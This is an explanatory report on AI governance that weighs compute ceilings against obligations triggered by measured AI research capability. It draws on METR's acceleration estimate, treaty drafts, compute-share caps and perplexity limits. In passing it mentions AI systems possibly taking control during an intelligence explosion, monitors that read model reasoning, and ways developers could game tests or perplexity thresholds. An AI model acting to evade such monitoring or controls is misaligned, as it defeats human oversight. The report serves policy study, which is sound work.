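# Combining a compute ceiling with obligations triggered by AI research capability

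## Background: AI systems that do AI research under a limit on compute

A compute ceiling is a fixed limit on how much computation an AI developer (a company or state body that trains advanced AI models) may use. A capability trigger is a level of skill at AI research, measured by tests. When a developer's models reach that level, the developer must take on duties that the parties agreed in advance, such as a waiting period before the new model may help build the next one. Some proposals for governing advanced AI combine the two in one agreement, with a ceiling that applies regardless of the test results.

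AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, and research can make models more capable without more compute. A compute ceiling alone therefore weakens over time, and it weakens faster as AI does more of the research. The case for combining the ceiling with obligations triggered by AI research capability starts from this problem.

### Compute, software progress and automated research

Compute is the computing work that AI chips do, measured in chip-hours or in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Much of a model's ability comes from its training run, a long computation in which chips adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well on its training material. The size of a run is its total FLOP, which has grown about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Much of the appeal of limiting compute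 is that large runs need thousands of chips in large buildings, so inspectors have something physical to count.

Developers can also get a better model from the same chips through software progress, which lets a model reach a given ability with less computing. *AI software progress*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, lists its components as better algorithms, data and training techniques. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), if software progress cuts the computing needed to a third each year, a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later.

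In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of improving AI, such as writing the code for an experiment, running it, or choosing which experiment to try next. Software progress comes largely from ordinary research and engineering, and *Mechanisms to Verify* warns that AI may take over this intellectual work relatively early. Software improvements also take effect quickly, since developers can use a better training method in the next training run, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build.

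### Effective compute

A simple relation joins the two sources of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a model's overall capability as its "effective compute", the product of training compute and the "compute multipliers" that researchers discover. In symbols:

effective compute = physical compute × software efficiency

Set software efficiency to 1 today and let it grow by a factor g each year, so that after t years it equals g^t. Under a ceiling the physical compute of the largest permitted run stays put, and all further growth comes from g^t. A run at the ceiling will match a run k times larger, done with today's methods, once g^t = k. Solving for t gives

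t = ln k / ln g

Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP, and software progress multiplies the effective compute of a run by g = 3 each year. A run at the cap will perform as well as a 10^27 FLOP run does today after ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.303 / 1.099, or about 2.1 years. If AI assistance doubles the pace of software progress, researchers make two years' gains in one, so g becomes 3 × 3 = 9. The same tenfold gain then takes about 1.05 years, without anyone exceeding the cap or buying more chips.

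Under this relation, the ceiling would have to fall by a factor of g every year to hold capability constant, to a third of the previous year's level at g = 3 and to a ninth at g = 9. *Mechanisms to Verify* similarly concludes that inspectors must either monitor a large pool of compute from the start or keep expanding it, because smaller and smaller clusters can reach a given capability.

### How fast software improves

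Published estimates of g differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a statistical model to many models' test scores, training compute and release dates. The fit implies that a year of software progress is worth about a sixfold increase in compute. When the analysis includes only models at the frontier of algorithmic quality, the central estimate rises to about 9, with a range of 3 to 40. Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster, collected several such estimates in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* and settled on about 6.3.

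*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher estimate than these. It measures how quickly later models reach a level that an earlier model has already reached, which may well be easier than reaching it for the first time. A reasonable central value for the leading developers' progress is 6× per year.

| Software gain per year (g) | What the figure stands for | Years to a tenfold gain | Years if the pace doubles |
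|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of the common range | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 | Worked example | 2.1 | 1.05 |
| 6 | Central estimate from test scores | 1.3 | 0.64 |
| 9 | Frontier of algorithmic quality | 1.05 | 0.52 |
| 60 | Catching up with existing models | 0.56 | 0.28 |

These numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates by close to a factor of ten.

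The estimates may overstate how fast software would improve under a compute ceiling, because they come from years in which training runs were growing, and some software improvements pay off only in large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured the combined gain from a set of innovations at a very small scale, about 10^15 FLOP, and found a factor of roughly 7.9, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for a decade of progress. At the scale of 2023, the change from the older LSTM networks to the transformer accounted for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a similar breakdown for 2012 to 2023, in which only about a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. That is about 9% a year, a rate at which a tenfold gain would take about 25 years.

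Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that past software gains would have looked much smaller without growing compute. If that pattern holds, a ceiling slows software progress as well as the growth of runs, and the table is too pessimistic about ceilings. But it would be rash to rely on this, for three reasons. First, a ceiling near the size of today's largest runs leaves developers every advantage that current methods already have at that size. Second, the breakdown stops in 2023, before most of the automation at issue here. Third, Epoch AI suspects that most software progress may come from better data, which the study of network designs does not capture well. The table is best read as showing what follows if software progress keeps its historical pace under a ceiling.

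### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

Until November 2026, people could mostly only guess whether AI was already raising that pace. That month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on a long study inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR examined whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before and how much of any change was due to AI.

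According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people examined Anthropic's internal records on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use from August 12 to October 29, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment. It saw scores for unreleased models but did not try those models itself, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The recent unreleased models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 times the old pace to about 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

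Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that the past year brought as much progress on benchmarks as the two years before it.

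The interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed move the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later climb, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3. It also based its judgment partly on evidence that Anthropic did not let it publish. The measured tasks have gradable answers, so it is unclear how far the gains extend to messier work.

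METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, while other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. With the pace at twice its old level, AI would be adding 80% of the old pace and everything else 20%. METR called this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. So far, AI mostly assists human researchers. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic researchers described early signs of this. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, highlights that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

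Under a compute ceiling, the number to put into the formula is the increase in software progress, not the doubling of overall progress, because only the software part remains. Anthropic's overall progress comes from both growing compute and software. If compute grows no faster than before and overall progress still doubles, software progress must have more than doubled. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, puts the increase at perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Starting from g = 6, an increase of that size would cut the time to a tenfold gain from about fifteen months to five or six.

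That calculation assumes that a ceiling doesn't affect the pace of research, which may be false. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that the pace of discovery varies with the square root of each. Doubling the pace without more experimental compute then requires research labour to become four times as productive, and tripling it requires nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers must now be getting a boost of about ten times. Staff put it at twelve times in informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. A ceiling that also limited experiments would make each further doubling of the pace harder to achieve, and the company METR observed was under no such ceiling.

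### The July 2026 letter and the Institute for Progress report

By the time METR began its work, many of the people doing this research had asked for a way to slow it. On July 28, 2026, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other developers published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signatories included senior executives, and the number of signatories later passed 1,300. They argued that capabilities might outrun human understanding and control, and that competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated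 AI development". They did not ask for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*), and they did not name a ceiling or a threshold.

A week later, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested the letter's argument in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They found support for the claim that developers are getting close to fully automated AI research, meaning research that AI systems run from end to end. The length of software tasks that models can complete was doubling roughly every seven months. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. Evidence on "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running,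 was less clear.

Fist and colleagues were much less sure how much acceleration would follow. In August, Anthropic's tests showed a new and steeper trend with its Mythos models, but independent testing by Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up. METR's assessment has since shifted the balance of evidence towards a real acceleration, at least at Anthropic. Other doubts that Fist and colleagues raised still stand. Full automation might only keep the existing trend going if compute for experiments runs short or each discovery takes more effort than the last. Data could also run short, and gains on problems with checkable answers might not carry over to other problems.

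Fist and colleagues thought the claim that automation would bring serious risks rested on qualitative arguments, which they could not rule out. New offensive abilities might arrive before defences do, models might improve faster than developers' means of controlling them, and a leading company might gain a dangerous amount of power. They thought the word "pacing" was too vague to guide policy and offered a conditional version, in which analysts would set thresholds for the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks. If a developer crossed one, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff out of that research and into wider use of existing AI or into safety work. Progress could still be much faster than it is today. They also thought thresholds could be politically useful, because people who disagree about how far automation will go may still be able to agree on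 what should happen if it crosses a threshold.

This is an if-then obligation, a duty that applies only once its trigger is met. It imposes little burden if the acceleration never comes, but someone must choose the right threshold and notice in time when a model passes it. A compute ceiling doesn't require measuring what models can do, but it becomes less effective at the rate worked out above. A layered agreement combines the two so that each is meant to compensate for the other's weakness. Whether that works depends on three questions. Does a second limit make an agreement harder to evade, or can a developer evade both in the same way? How much more must inspectors check, given that one limit concerns chips and the other concerns what models can do? Which limit applies when a developer is under the ceiling but over the trigger, or the reverse?

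## What a compute ceiling limits

An agreement can place a compute ceiling on a single training run, later changes to a finished model, a cluster of chips, or the share of a developer's compute used for research. Inspectors can count runs and chips fairly easily, but limits on them don't restrict most automated AI research. A limit on the research share does, but someone must decide which work counts as research.

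### Four kinds of ceiling

The most familiar ceiling caps the total FLOP of one training run. To apply it, negotiators have to define what a run includes and how to count its FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, includes any process that adjusts a model's internal numbers, from the main training run to later fine-tuning. Because chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, the treaty counts either the actual operations or the equivalent number at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher, so a developer gains nothing by switching number formats.

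A compute ceiling on each training run does little to restrain automated AI research. The ceiling covers only training, so a developer could run thousands of research agents (AI systems that carry out research tasks on their own) around the clock without any of that compute counting toward it. The ceiling also doesn't limit how many training runs a developer does. At half their rated speed, 100,000 H100 chips perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so under a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP they could finish a run of the maximum size every two or three days.

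The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* says final training runs use only about 10% of research and development compute, a figure that comes mainly from an estimate for one company in one year. Most of the rest goes into experiments and other work that produces software progress. A compute ceiling on each run may still slow this work somewhat, because the value of some ideas only becomes clear in very large runs.

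An agreement can also set a separate, lower ceiling for post-training, the further training that developers do after a model's main run. Scher and colleagues apply their post-training ceiling to any further training of models that predate the agreement as well. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, and many of their developers had published the weights, the internal numbers that make up a model. A treaty could not recall the published models, but it could limit how much anyone retrains them. A post-training ceiling would therefore restrict a developer that wanted to train an existing model into a better AI researcher, but not one that only used better prompts, which leave the weights unchanged.

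A cluster ceiling limits either the number of chips in a cluster, converted into H100-equivalents, or their combined speed in FLOP per second. One H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so a limit of 10^19 FLOP per second allows roughly 10,000 of them. Such a limit slows down everything on the cluster, including research agents. But agents working on separate tasks don't need the fast connections between chips that large training runs need, so a developer could spread them over many permitted clusters. Another drawback is that a cluster ceiling restricts service to customers as much as research.

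The capabilities research share is the part of a developer's compute used to make models more capable. To measure it, the developer logs every job, converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs by purpose. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) include experiments, data generation and training, as well as the developer's own use of AI models for any of these. Every hour that a research agent works therefore uses part of the allowance, however small its experiments are. Dean and Larsen concede that they have no precise definition of capabilities work. As a precaution, they count anything that improves capabilities, even if it also serves safety.

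### The agreement drafted at MIRI

Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until developers can build it safely. They think this could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and either could veto the decisions of its technical body. The main limits are these:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
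| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training run from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

In the monitored band, a developer must hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP before training starts. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must each approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods from an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. The band also helps the technical body track software progress, because an unfamiliar method in the code would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

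The limit of 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, fits the FLOP limits. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The fit is looser for post-training, because a group that ignored its duty to report could use the same chips to retrain a published model up to the 10^23 FLOP ceiling in about 73 days.

Because capabilities can also rise through better methods, Scher and colleagues add a separate ban on dangerous research. It covers training methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, and ways of training across scattered sites that would escape monitoring. It also covers better AI chips and ways of making them. The technical body would divide this research into a controlled category, which governments monitor, and a prohibited one. Research on particular applications, such as medical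 diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

They call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but think that a ceiling cannot last without them. At the historical rate they use, a threefold gain in compute efficiency each year, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need far less compute from the start.

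In principle, the ban also covers automated research, since it depends on the subject of the work and not on who does it. But Scher and colleagues say it is much harder to check that an existing model isn't doing forbidden research than to check that nobody is training a new model. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously good enough at such research for this to matter much, but METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this is no longer true. Scher and colleagues also accepted that once models can automate much of AI development, an agreement has to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which takes more intrusive measures. Their FLOP limits therefore offer less protection now than they did in August 2025.

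### Thresholds in other drafts

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set numerical thresholds. Those four are the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre).

| Draft | Ban on runs above (FLOP) | Ban on clusters above (FLOP per second) | Licence or monitoring for runs above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring for clusters above (FLOP per second) |
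|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | None | 10^22 | 16 H100s, about 1.6 × 10^16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^19 | 10^25 | 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^20 | 10^25 | 10^18 |

Only Scher and colleagues set a figure for post-training. Miotti and colleagues instead require a licence for changes that make a model more capable, whatever their size. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny, so their entry may look firmer than it is.

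The lowest and highest bans in the drafts differ by a factor of 1,000. If software progress is 6× a year, the central estimate given earlier, then in about 3.9 years a run at 10^24 FLOP would match a run at 10^27 FLOP with today's methods.

The thresholds also reflect different aims. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, so a ban at 10^24 would forbid runs of a size that many companies have already done. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 partly to leave a margin for software progress, and they point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made navies scrap existing warships. The drafts that set the ban at 10^27 leave more room for growth and rely on licensing below it. None of the thresholds in the comparison limits the research share.

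### Moving compute out of capabilities research

Dean and Larsen published a proposal to limit that share in November 2026. It came out of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. A week after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, the group had listed some tentative options in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The new proposal has two steps. AI companies would regularly publish how they use their compute, with an outside auditor checking the figures, and they would then move compute from capabilities research to other uses. Dean and Larsen illustrate the shift with an example company:

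| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The table leaves out a small amount of customer traffic that the company also trains on. If that traffic counts as capabilities work, the total falls from 66% to 20%. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, so the company could keep earning money from its chips while its research slowed.

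The companion blog post, Larsen and Dean (2026), considers a stricter cap of 15% from January 2027. They roughly estimate that the cap would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, by a year. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent AI systems from taking control. They want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, such as the MIRI agreement.

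Any such estimate needs a model of how the pace of research depends on compute. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Since 10^0.7 is about 5, this amounts to

pace ∝ compute^0.7

Going from 64% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3, which would make research about 4.3^0.7 = 2.8 times slower. Work that would have taken seven months would take about nineteen, a delay of one year. This calculation is simplified, but it shows the estimate is plausible if the explosion would otherwise take somewhat more than half a year.

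Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model like Cotra's, with slightly different weights for labour and compute:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour stays the same, a 4.3-fold cut in research compute makes progress only about 1.9 times slower. But AI labour runs on the same chips. If AI agents did all the research and their output was proportional to their compute, labour and compute would both fall 4.3-fold and progress would be 4.3 times slower. A cap on the share of compute used for research therefore becomes more effective as research is automated, whereas a ceiling on training runs becomes less effective.

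Tadepalli also argues that Anthropic had good reason to expand its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive. Accounting for this, he puts AI's share of the speed-up at Anthropic below half, compared with METR's 80%. If he is right, limits on research compute would affect more of the speed-up than METR's figure suggests.

The effect of the cap may not last, because 15% of a growing stock of chips is a growing amount of compute. If a company triples its total compute every year, then after about 16 months 15% of its compute will equal the 64% it started with. An absolute limit does not rise with the stock of chips, and the essay on slowing AI development proposes one for each company's yearly R&D compute, counting failed runs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) suggests that growth matters more than a single cut. In its model, halving the growth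 rate of compute halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. A share cap works quickly, and *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) proposes combining it with waiting periods for the longer term.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) casts some doubt on taking compute from capabilities research. In Gan's economic model, a regulator can take compute for safety research from customers or from capabilities research. In one version of the model, taking it from customers lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, which is within one percentage point of the result under the best rule he tested that also cuts capabilities research. However, the model limits in advance how long the regulator may delay any capability, so it is not a good test of a proposal whose main purpose is delay.

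### Why a ceiling can serve as a backstop

A backstop is a simple limit that still holds when a more precise rule fails. A FLOP ceiling suits this role because inspectors can apply it without judging what a model can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they settled on limiting compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous abilities can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for.

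The research share is less suitable as a backstop because it depends on judgements about the purpose of each job. The essay on slowing AI development therefore pairs its limit on research compute with a ceiling on individual runs. A company might pass off some of its research as service to customers, but a huge training run would be harder to disguise. The ceiling on runs also stops a company from using its whole yearly allowance on one enormous model.

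The main objection to a FLOP ceiling is that it also stops harmless runs. A large model for driving cars or studying proteins may use as much compute as a general-purpose one without bringing anyone closer to superintelligence. To address this, Scher and colleagues would let their proposed technical body allow and supervise runs above the ceiling for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and other uses it considers safe.

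Exemptions answer much of the objection, but they bring back some of the judgement the ceiling was meant to avoid. Officials would have to decide in advance whether a run is safe. That is easier for a model trained only on medical scans than for a general model, because they can inspect its data and purpose without predicting a wide range of abilities. The exemptions should therefore stay narrow, or the ceiling will no longer work as a backstop.

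### Lowering a ceiling over time

If software improves 3× a year, a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP after two years to hold capability constant. At 6× a year, the figure would be about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP. An agreement that aims only to slow progress could keep its ceiling fixed or raise it gradually, as the essay on slowing AI development suggests.

Lowering the ceiling makes enforcement harder, because violators then need fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect data centres above roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. Suppose a dangerous training run needs a cluster of 100,000 chips today. If software progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 6 each year, 10,000 chips would be enough after about 1.3 years. The research ban in the MIRI draft is partly meant to slow software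 progress so that the ceiling doesn't have to fall as fast.

Someone also has to decide when to lower the ceiling and by how much. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. The technical body would base its proposals on tests of models from the monitored band. Al Ramiah and colleagues similarly suggest adjusting the threshold when a model reaches a given test score with less compute than earlier models needed. So although inspectors can enforce a FLOP ceiling without measuring capability, the people who set its level will need such measurements before long.

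## Obligations triggered by measured research capability

Take a simple rule: if a government tester finds that a new model scores above 180 on a general capability index, the developer must wait 60 days before using that model to improve others. To write such an if-then obligation, negotiators have to settle:

- the quantity to measure (here, the index score)
- the threshold (180)
- who measures it (a government tester, though it could be the developer or an outside evaluator)
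- when they measure it (before the model starts work inside the company, since developers use models for research before releasing them)
- the duty that follows (a wait)
- how the duty ends (after 60 days, whatever anyone has learned by then)

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive each published a proposal of this kind that left some of these points open.

### General capability indices

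The Epoch Capabilities Index is the easiest measure to adopt because it already exists and outsiders can calculate it for any public model. METR used a version of it at Anthropic. Epoch AI puts every test score on a scale from 0 to 1, with random guessing at 0, and adjusts for known errors in the questions.

The scores are too imprecise for a sharp threshold. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 152, with an interval from about 149 to 157. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, cites an Epoch estimate that the best score rises by 16.6 points a year. At that rate the interval covers almost six months of progress, so two honest testers could disagree for about that long over whether a model had crossed the threshold.

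The index also measures general ability, while the obligation concerns research ability, so a model could gain many points from tests that have little to do with AI research.

### Tests of research skill

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures research ability more directly, by testing how well a model designs experiments and learns from the results. It has eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The model being tested only describes the experiments. A second model, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on a single H100 chip, so that differences in coding skill don't affect the score. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

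Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits and with the same coding model. They took the best human attempt at each task as the baseline and defined a "compute multiplier":

compute multiplier = chip-hours the expert needs ÷ chip-hours the model needs

Both figures are the time taken to reach the same score, which is the lower of the two final scores. If the expert took 40 hours to reach it and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. The best of the 20 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since.

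Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final results regardless of how much compute a model used. This measure doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. Over a year, the first measure would grow 16-fold and the second about 1.8-fold, so a trigger set at "twice the best expert" would take effect at very different times depending on which measure the negotiators chose.

TasteVal probably overstates the models' research capability. Its tasks give quick, clear scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by about half, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. None of the 540 submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature. TasteVal also doesn't test whether models can choose problems worth solving. The models were worse than the experts at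 telling a real improvement from noise.

On the other hand, the models might do better if testers spent more. An older model, Opus 5.0, became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient when it had to think longer between experiments, and the total cost was 53% higher. That estimate is uncertain too, but it means a trigger has to specify how much testers spend. Otherwise a developer could keep a model under the threshold by spending little on the tests.

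On another test, models have not yet caught up with people. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. A trigger set at "human-level research judgement" would therefore already have been met on the earlier test but not on this one. Negotiators should define the trigger by a particular test and score rather than by a phrase like that.

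TasteVal also shows that a general index is a poor proxy for research skill. Before GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, the test's measure of research skill, the compute multiplier, doubled with every 15.7 points on the Epoch index. Since then it has doubled with every 4.6 points, so a 15.7-point rise now multiplies it by about eleven. An index threshold based on the old relation would have triggered obligations far too late.

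### Observed acceleration

A trigger can instead depend on how fast a developer's models are improving, a pace that METR estimated had roughly doubled at Anthropic. This pace reflects what tests leave out, including choosing problems and coordinating large projects. If AI systems do well on research tests but don't speed up real development, the trigger doesn't fire.

Evaluators can measure an acceleration only after it has begun, and they need data from several models to distinguish it from chance. They also need internal records to separate AI's contribution from that of more chips or staff. By contrast, they can get test scores for a single model before it does any research.

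### Pre-training perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposes using perplexity, a measure that developers already record. In pre-training, the main training run, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Someone gives the model the first three words and notes the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They repeat this for every token in the test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results:

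log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69. Its perplexity would be 2, equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text and that other techniques mainly put this intelligence to use. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, is an attractive measure for an agreement that already has a compute ceiling because it falls with both more chips and better pre-training methods, while FLOP counts capture only the chips. It falls whether people or AI systems found the better method.

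*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reprints a passage that describes the limit. Pachocki expects major new capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

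Pachocki names four difficulties, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list as follows:

- **Comparison between companies.** Models split text into tokens differently. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, as Davidmanheim points out, which lowers their perplexity per token and would put them closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to adjust for, and Ivanov has made such an adjustment for 19 models.
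- **No direct link to what models can do.** A perplexity figure doesn't tell anyone whether a model can run a research project or break into a network.
- **Progress outside pre-training.** Developers can make a model much more capable in later training without changing its perplexity.
- **An unknown floor.** No text is perfectly predictable, so there is some lowest possible perplexity, but nobody knows what it is or how far away it is.

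Progress outside pre-training is the most serious of these. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the models became far more capable. Using models with published weights, Ivanov estimated that scores on the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed perplexity, about 52% as fast as the scores of the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov doubts that the same can be assumed of the leading companies, but if it holds for them, a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace of progress.

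Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project add that developers could game the measure. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to any token containing that letter. An auditor would notice that trick, but it is less clear what counts as cheating when a company changes how it splits text into tokens or trains for something other than predicting the next token.

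Larsen and colleagues also warn of an overhang, meaning unused progress that allows a sudden jump later. Researchers would keep finding better methods while the limit stopped companies from using them in new models. If a rival stole the methods, or the limit ended, capabilities could climb very quickly. Pachocki also doesn't say who would decide whether a company has crossed the line. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because they think a delay is valuable even if companies later make up some of the lost progress, but they would add a limit on research into pre-training methods.

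Perplexity is more useful as one of several triggers than as the only one. It would catch gains in pre-training that a FLOP ceiling misses, but an agreement that relied on it alone would leave developers free to train existing models into better researchers.

### The duties that follow

The lightest duty is more testing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that the law require every frontier developer to assess risks and submit to outside tests. Developers would make these assessments when they start training a new frontier model and again when they start using it internally, without waiting for public release. Amodei would also require embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. He would apply these duties to all frontier developers, but an agreement could reserve the most burdensome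 checks for models above a trigger.

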